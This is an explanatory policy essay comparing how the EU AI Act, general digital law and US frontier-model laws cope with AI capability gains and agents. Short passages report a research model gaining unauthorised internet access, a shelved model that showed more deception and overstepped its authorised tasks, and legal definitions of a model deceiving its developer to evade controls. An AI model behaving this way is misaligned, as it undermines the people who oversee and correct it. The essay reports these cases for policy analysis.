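| Part of the Act | Examples | Main rules | Applies from |
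|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, reading workers' emotions, scraping the web to build face databases | Nobody may sell or use such systems, with a few exceptions | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, plus testing and incident reports for the most capable | August 2025 |
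| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Recruitment, policing, safety parts in lifts | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties under the Act.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and migration. If a system with a listed use does only a narrow task, such as putting CVs into a standard format, its provider can classify it as not high-risk, but then has to record the reasons and register the system. This exception does not cover tools that profile people.

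The high-risk rules copy European product safety law. A provider of recruitment software checks its own system against the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, much as a toy manufacturer does. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) argue that this extends a technical method to areas that need different expertise. Certifying that a hiring tool respects fundamental rights is much harder than testing whether a lift's brake holds.

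### From uses to models

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act did not mention general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments could not simply add these models to the list of high-risk uses, because a model with no particular use does not fit into a risk class. They gave the models a separate chapter instead.

In November 2023, when negotiations on the Act were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy objected that it should regulate applications and not the technology. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, made a similar argument with other industry groups. France and Germany also had an interest in the outcome, since two of Europe's most promising model developers were based there, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

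The compromise kept the chapter but put most of the burden on a few developers. All developers must document their models and help the companies that build on them. Only those whose models count as carrying "systemic risk" have heavier duties, such as testing the models and reporting incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which more than 25 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed by October 2025.

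### Did the exception make the Act last longer?

The three governments were right that the chapter on models departed from neutrality. Ojanen accepts this, but argues that the departure made the Act more future-proof. The argument is based on a close reading of nine policy documents from EU institutions, industry and civil society, including the Act itself, that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing. Ojanen examined three things that might keep the law useful: how much it covers, how well it anticipates risks, and whether the authorities can enforce and update it.

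The Act succeeds most clearly in its coverage, because it has a chapter on models and defines AI broadly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had complained that the broad definition breached technology neutrality, because only machine learning that people cannot interpret needed new rules. Ojanen replies that the think tank is in effect asking for a technology-specific rule.

The technology-neutral parts are weaker at anticipating risks. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which may leave out the ones that matter most in a fast-moving field. Industry-led standards bodies decide much of what the requirements mean in practice. The Commission can add new high-risk uses to the list, but only within the areas already on it. It can also update several technical rules without a new statute, which keeps the law current but takes decisions away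 from the elected Parliament.

Documents like these show what people hoped the Act would do, and it had only just begun to apply when Ojanen wrote. Ojanen concedes that the Act's resilience is only potential and depends on enforcement, which political support for deregulation could weaken. But the finding about models is fairly safe, because without its chapter on models the Act would have imposed no duties on a developer such as OpenAI for the model itself.

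Later events partly support Ojanen. The duties for model developers began on schedule in August 2025, while the EU postponed the more neutral high-risk rules. But the Commission directly supervises a small number of model developers, whereas the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and technical standards for very different products. That difference probably explains more of the delay than how the rules were drafted.

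*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, an article in the Network Law Review, rejects the aim of future-proof AI rules. It argues that AI develops properties nobody can predict, while the EU still writes rules as though technology advanced in a straight line. This is a good reason to distrust any rule that depends on a forecast, but it does not favour general law in particular. A law can also become outdated because it assumes that technology will stay the same, as the Stored Communications Act did.

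### A fixed picture of the supply chain

Some of the Act's assumptions are about companies rather than technology. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) accept that AI can have its own law and praise the Act's definition of an AI system. But they criticise the Act for assuming a simple chain, in which one company develops a model, another builds a system on it and a third uses the system.

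A hiring assistant might combine two models, one of which learned from the output of a third. The firm that sells the assistant might rent both models through a cloud provider's online marketplace. The cloud provider may be the only company that can see problems across many customers, yet the Act barely deals with such marketplaces. AI agents also fit this supply chain poorly, because much of their risk depends on how customers deploy them.

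Meyers and colleagues compare this with EU telecoms law. In 2002 the EU defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network. The definition named no technology, but it rested on the assumption that the company offering a call also carried it. Calls between two Skype users travelled over other companies' internet connections, so they largely escaped the rules for telephone companies, although they did the same job as phone calls. Telephone companies complained for years, until the EU brought internet calling services into its 2018 telecoms code.

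The chain also leaves a gap after a product goes on sale, because developers of models below the systemic-risk tier have no duty to report serious incidents. If an update to such a model makes the hiring assistant rank older applicants lower, the firm that sells the assistant has to deal with the problem, but the Act does not require the developer to warn other firms that use the model.

Meyers and colleagues recommend "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing work among companies unless there is a good reason. They would still make one company mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated checks. Once it is on sale, every company involved would have to share what the others need to deal with harm. They also want the EU's AI Office to give guidance on what to share, industry to build a system for reporting incidents across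 sectors, and regulators to reconsider the compute threshold.

Amazon and Microsoft, which both run marketplaces for other companies' models, are among the organisations that supported the paper. Its proposals would give such companies more to do, although through general principles and industry schemes they could help to shape. The paper also underrates an advantage of fixed roles, which is that a rejected applicant or a regulator knows from the start which company has to answer. General digital law has fixed roles too, and the GDPR's "controller" role, which dates from 1995, has aged at least as badly as the roles in AI laws.

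### One hiring assistant, three laws

Adding the AI Act to general law also means that several laws can regulate the same task. Suppose a small firm sells employers a hiring assistant that ranks applicants, runs on another company's model and includes a desktop app. The app matters because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for connected devices and software, but generally not for services used only through a browser. That law's main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment tools.

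The firm is the provider under the AI Act and usually a processor under the GDPR.

| The firm's task | AI Act | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system secure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a technical file, sign a declaration, add the CE mark | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assess risks | To health, safety and rights | To applicants, if the firm uses their data for itself | To cybersecurity | Partly |
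| Report incidents | Serious harm, usually within 15 days | Data breaches, to the regulator within 72 hours or promptly to the employer | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | Partly |
| Keep records | Automatic logs of the system's operation | How the firm handles personal data | Security-related activity | Partly |
| Check the data for bias | Yes | No | No | No |
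| Let a person oversee the system | Yes | Only for fully automated decisions, and mainly the employer's duty | No | No |
| Have a legal basis for training on applications | No | Yes | No | No |
| Provide security updates | No specific period | No specific period | Usually for at least five years | No |

Only two of the nine rows are full duplicates, and EU law already removes much of the extra work in those. If the assistant meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the firm's declaration covers it. One technical file and one declaration can serve both laws. The GDPR's duty to keep personal data secure remains separate.

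Rules that only partly overlap cause more trouble. If a hack exposes applicants' data, a company might have to report it under two or three laws, to different authorities and by different deadlines. The laws can also conflict directly. An applicant may have a right to have personal data deleted, while the AI Act requires the system to keep logs that may contain it. Graux and colleagues found that neither law gives companies a workable way to resolve this.

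The employers who buy the assistant have overlapping duties of their own. The GDPR usually requires them to assess its impact on applicants' privacy. If they are public bodies or provide public services, the AI Act also requires them to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Both laws use "high risk", but under the GDPR it depends on the circumstances, while under the AI Act it depends mainly on a list. Graux and colleagues also ask what happens when the firm updates the assistant. If the change is large, the firm has to check the system again, but neither law makes clear whether employers must repeat their own assessments.

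The study found similar overlaps with the Data Act, the Digital Services Act and the EU's cybersecurity directive. Graux and colleagues think that many of these duties make sense individually, but that applying them all to the same companies causes problems. Small firms are affected most because they have fewer lawyers. The study is a legal analysis of a law that was only partly in force, so it is more reliable on where duties overlap than on how much they cost.

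### A future without an AI Act

Graux and colleagues still see two reasons why AI might warrant its own law. The first is that AI systems can act in ways nobody fully anticipated. The second is that the risks depend on the choices of several companies, and combining AI systems can make each one's faults worse. Older laws tend to rely on someone being able to trace a harm, foresee a misuse and identify a single responsible party.

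Yet the same study's long-term model has no separate AI Act. It starts with a statement of common principles for digital regulation, which could build on the 2022 declaration on digital rights. General laws would then cover subjects such as fundamental rights, competition and product compliance for all digital products and services, and a simpler set of regulators would apply them consistently. Graux and colleagues point out that the EU has no Cloud Computing Act or Quantum Computing Act either. Eight months later the Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act, though that proposal mostly concerns computing capacity and dependence on foreign suppliers.

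The two reasons and the model are compatible only if general law is changed to handle systems that behave unpredictably and harms that several companies cause together. That could help more people than an AI statute does, including an applicant rejected by a spreadsheet. It would also mean rewriting many laws at once, and the EU has been negotiating just a few amendments to the GDPR for over a year. Graux and colleagues call their model "naïve" in the short or even medium term, and use it mainly to judge smaller reforms. For now they recommend joint guidance from regulators, shared templates for the overlapping assessments and simpler rules on what counts as high-risk.

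### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but much of what companies needed to comply was missing. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write the technical standards. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers only how providers manage quality.

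National governments were late too. Many missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, the head of a trade body for testing companies told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Without those authorities, testing companies could not get official approval to check AI systems. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks this delay mattered more than the missing standards, because companies can prove compliance in other ways but the law cannot work without enforcers.

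The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. If the hiring assistant is on the market before 2 December 2027, the firm can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it changes the design significantly.

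Other changes simplified the Act. Companies now only have to take measures that help staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. All small and medium-sized providers can use a simpler quality system previously reserved for the smallest. Providers that classify a listed system as not high-risk have to publish less about it. The Omnibus also restates the link with the Cyber Resilience Act and requires the Commission to identify by August 2027 where product laws already protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act.

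The Omnibus also added rules. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers tools designed for this purpose, and other tools whose providers lack reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and repeatable. Under strict conditions, another provision lets more companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Graux and colleagues had warned that the original Act encouraged such checks without giving companies a sufficient legal basis for them under the GDPR.

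### What each side makes of it

People who prefer general law can point out that the EU postponed the most detailed part of its AI statute before it protected anyone, while discrimination law and the GDPR covered hiring tools throughout. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade association for small technology firms, says its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate and that the Omnibus addresses several of their concerns. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, says the changes make compliance easier and keep the law's main provisions.

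The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus leaves most of its faults in place. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that a standard meant for healthcare, policing and education alike may suit one field and be of little use in another. A firm waiting for such a standard may still be waiting in December 2027. Raposo also argues that uncertain rules favour companies with enough money and lawyers to cope with them, so the delay may not help small firms much.

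Supporters of the Act blame the way the EU has carried it out. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, several campaign groups call the changes a rollback of safeguards that had not yet started to apply. They wanted guidance, money and strong enforcement instead, and they warn that companies will now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Caroli's account of the missing authorities supports the view that implementation is the problem, since governments that are slow to appoint regulators could delay a general law just as easily.

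Raposo considers the ban on fake intimate images a good rule that closes a gap. AlgorithmWatch agrees that the harm is severe but objects to adding the ban late, in a law that lawmakers presented as technical simplification. The ban is a fairly good example of what an AI-specific rule can add. A 2024 directive requires EU countries, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share manipulated intimate images without consent, but it mainly targets the people who make and share the images. The new ban also applies to the companies that supply the tools.

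The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into machinery law. AlgorithmWatch objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas AI in a factory can also set the pace of work, assign tasks and monitor staff. The Commission must add requirements for safety-related AI to machinery law, with protection consistent with the AI Act's. These must apply by 2 August 2028, and until then nobody can compare the two sets of rules in practice.

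## Which approach copes better with sudden gains in capability?

The more AI changes between August 2026 and December 2027, the more the EU's sixteen-month postponement of its rules for high-risk uses will matter. The best-known measure of how fast AI is changing comes from METR, a non-profit that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

### How fast AI is improving

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve puts its chance of success at 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about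 an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone, and the model usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this person is a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who doesn't know the project. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

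Models do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful, although the newest models came closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and reward. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

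Estimates of how fast AI is improving are more reliable than any single model's score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also found a modelling mistake in its own analysis, and correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

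Successive doublings of an AI's time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, length has little effect on difficulty for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

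Progress inside the companies may be faster than it appears from public information. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What a delay costs

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, its growth while a rule is on the way is

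growth = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months after OpenAI reported that enough people used its search function to qualify. In that time the horizon doubled about 2.8 times, which is roughly sevenfold growth. If the doubling time is off by 10%, the growth was between six and eight and a half times.

Using the current doubling time to measure the lag of older laws would exaggerate it, because AI used to improve more slowly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table applies those rates to three European responses to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

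| Response | Law | Lag | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy temporarily bans ChatGPT | GDPR | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| Data protection regulators issue Opinion 28/2024 on AI models | GDPR | 24 months | 14 times |
| Duties for model developers apply | AI Act | 32 months | 44 times |

At today's doubling time, the last figure would be nearly 500.

General law responded faster because it was already in force. But the GDPR's responses concerned personal data, and neither limited what a model could do. The formula also measures growth in one kind of ability, which may have little to do with the harm a rule addresses. On the current trend, the horizon would grow about 22-fold during the EU's sixteen-month postponement, but a recruitment tool that marks down career gaps does much the same harm however well models write software. Delaying rules about cyberattacks would do more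 harm, because the danger there comes from programming skill.

The trend could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and projected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate still implies about tenfold growth a year. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

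### Compute thresholds

A law for frontier models has to define in advance which models are dangerous enough to regulate, a problem that general law mostly avoids. Such laws usually rely on training computation. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the US state laws start at 10^26. Developers plan their training runs, so before anyone can test or sell a model, they know roughly how much computation its training will use. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

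The EU threshold goes out of date as training needs less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace has continued, a developer would now need about an eleventh of the computation to match a model that was at the threshold in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a third of the threshold's computation to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The reasoning model that it built on V3 a month later came close to OpenAI's best public model.

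Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, which passes on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Since late 2024 they have also made models more capable by having them reason at length before answering. This computation happens each time someone uses the model, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold. Two customers may get different abilities from the same model, depending on how much reasoning they pay for.

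*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a compute threshold could catch harmless systems such as climate models. That is a fair criticism of a threshold used alone, but the EU and state laws avoid the problem by applying their thresholds only to models with broad, general abilities.

Lawmakers knew that the thresholds would become outdated. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. At the current pace, the time horizon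 grows about tenfold between annual reviews.

### Capability tests

A law could instead cover models based on what they can do. Strictly speaking, the AI Act already does this. Its heavier duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A standard like this rises as the most advanced models improve, but someone has to measure the capabilities.

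Measuring AI capability has become harder. Cotra reports that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it covered this one. METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using, and in November it moved to harder ones. Harder tests take a lot of work to make. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

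Wang and colleagues give a deeper reason for the difficulty. Someone testing a recruitment tool knows its purpose, can limit the test to job applications, and can expect another tester to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single use, so testers use general benchmarks, and a good score is often weak evidence of how well the model will do in a particular setting. Customers also change a model's behaviour when they train it further or write their own instructions.

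These problems are a stronger objection to using test results to decide whether a law applies than to requiring tests at all. A developer doesn't need a precise score to notice that its model can break into a hospital's network. Most frontier laws therefore require testing but use something easier to measure to decide whether they apply.

### The size of the company

California and New York combine a compute threshold with an entity-based rule. They place their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold doesn't depend on predicting which new ability will be dangerous.

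A company can build a dangerous model before it has much revenue, though. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has raised billions of dollars and has said that its first product will be a safe superintelligence. It could have one of the world's most capable models and hardly any revenue. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company sooner. Neither a revenue threshold nor a spending threshold would help much if cheaper training let many small firms match what the largest could do a year or two earlier.

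### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, in which developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). They would promise not to cross a limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

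Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. The usual score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

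Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He does not know what they will be, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". The strongest argument for the measure is that a limit on perplexity could apply before anyone had discovered the new ability. Cheaper training would not make the limit obsolete, as it does a compute threshold, because perplexity measures the result of training and not the cost.

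Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but objected that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. This is a serious gap, because much of the recent progress in programming came from that stage. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

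The scores aren't directly comparable between companies either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each have a total −log p of 800 on the same page. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, for example by measuring per word.

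Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warns that if companies stop at a limit but keep improving their training methods, the gains accumulate, and the next model after the limit lifts could be a much larger jump. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computation.

### Function and consequences

Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers target what people use AI for and how it affects others, and mostly avoid technical triggers. Their reason is that one general-purpose model can write children's stories, screen tenants and draft contracts, and these uses have almost no risks in common. A rule for the model itself has to ignore the details that make each use dangerous, so it tends to cover many uses but none in depth.

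They make an exception for rules based on technical properties when three conditions hold: technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms, such as burdens on harmless uses. They think catastrophic risks may justify such rules, because acting after the harm would be too late, and cite AI help with biological weapons as a possible case.

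These conditions are a good test, but whether frontier models meet them depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which is still disputed. Wang and colleagues ask for evidence of plausibility, and for new capabilities much of that evidence comes from the tests that frontier laws require.

### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all target catastrophic risks from frontier models. The table compares the first two with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

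| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The same | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
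| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve a biological weapon, for example, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York imposes similar duties and has opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois also requires independent audits, starting in 2028.

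The EU Code's safety chapter says developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. Developers set their own levels of acceptable risk and commit not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them. Meta refused to sign the Code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only this chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

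These duties still apply when a model gains a new ability, because they require developers to look for risks and do not try to list every dangerous skill. Incident reports can also keep pace, since the time horizon grows by only about a tenth in 15 days at the current rate. The weakness is that the developer mostly decides how much risk is too much. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue line, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

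Authorities have had little time to enforce these laws. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, the Commission gained the power to fine model developers only in August 2026, and SB 53 has applied for eleven months. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. A company can give this kind of answer more easily if its framework is vague.

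### What general law does meanwhile

General law applies to AI whatever its capability, so nobody has to amend a statute or run a capability test when a model suddenly improves. If a model learns to find flaws in hospital software, a criminal who uses it to break in violates existing computer-crime laws. The developer may be liable for negligence, and regulators can act if the developer misled customers about the model's safety.

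But these laws mostly apply after harm or a sale. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only for its own research may have no customer to mislead, no defective product on the market and no victim who could sue.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". US securities law, which dates from the 1930s, requires companies to describe material risks to investors before they go public. The law provided an early warning in this case, but only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public.

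General law can also become outdated, even without a threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators trace how a harm happens and ask which practical obstacles the existing law relies on. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials, a laboratory and time, and biosecurity rules focus on the materials and laboratories. An AI model that supplies only knowledge leaves those obstacles in place. If a model found a way to make a pathogen from ordinary ingredients, rules that restrict access to dangerous samples would become much less effective, even though their wording would still be technology-neutral.

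### Who held back in 2026

Companies made the most important decisions to hold back advanced AI in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

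OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) adds that the model showed more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The law probably required little of this. SB 53 does not set a maximum level of deception or oblige a developer to stop training. It does require developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might have been unlawful if OpenAI's framework ruled it out. The EU Code works similarly, since OpenAI signed it and promised not to proceed with a model whose risks it judged unacceptable. Both may therefore have made it riskier to ignore bad test results. Nobody outside the company can say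 how much they mattered compared with its own worries, its reputation and the threat of lawsuits.

Even the duty to report may not have applied to the September incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A research model gaining limited internet access might meet neither definition.

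Companies could give earlier warning of sudden gains if they regularly published figures on how quickly their own work is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has released its own numbers and plans to let outside evaluators check them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires other developers to do the same, so a government watching for the next jump in capability would have the clearest view of Anthropic.

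## Which approach copes better with AI agents?

Anthropic proposes to measure, among other things, how well people oversee AI agents. This matters to the law too. Most rules assume that a person decides each important step, or at least sees the result before it affects anyone else, but an agent can take hundreds of steps before anyone looks.

### What agents change

Suppose the employer in the hiring case replaces its ranking tool with an agent and tells it on Friday to fill a vacancy. Over the weekend the agent searches networking sites, writes to 200 people, reads their replies, books ten interviews and drops everyone else. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

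The agent also acts on other people's systems. A networking site may ban automated visitors even when the employer has an account and has told the agent to use it. In a similar dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permission as the user who sends it.

Several companies may contribute to a single act by an AI agent. If a hiring agent turns down older candidates, the fault may lie with the company that developed the model, the one that built the agent, the one that supplied its calendar tool, or the employer that wrote its instructions. It may also arise only from the combination of their work.

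Much of the law on wrongdoing depends on what somebody intended or knew, but an AI agent may do something that would be fraud or hacking if a person did it, without anyone wanting it to happen.

### Testing the AI Act against agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, opens with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers for drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

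The losses were trivial, but they illustrate why agents fit the Act badly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when a company releases it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that companies have distinct roles. An agent's risks depend on the tools it uses and the people it deals with, and these change every day. Meyers and colleagues had already criticised the Act's fixed roles, and agents make that problem worse because the model's developer, the agent's builder and the user each lack information that the others hold.

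Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that alone brings few duties. The high-risk rules cover a recruitment agent, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. They usually don't cover a general assistant that writes e-mails, books travel and edits spreadsheets, even if it could screen applicants if asked.

Gardhouse and colleagues then examine five problems.

- *Performance.* The Act's measures of quality are accuracy, consistency and robustness. They suit a tool that gives one answer at a time better than an agent that has to finish a long task. Robustness comes closest, but it is hard to achieve in practice.
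- *Misuse.* The Act says relatively little about people who use agents to do harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models demands much more, including strong cybersecurity.
- *Privacy.* An agent that handles both someone's work and private life may carry information from one into the other. The Act does not adequately deal with this.
- *Equity.* The Act does little to make an agent's decisions fair or to spread the benefits of agents more evenly.
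- *Oversight.* The Act relies on people supervising systems that companies buy precisely so that people don't have to.

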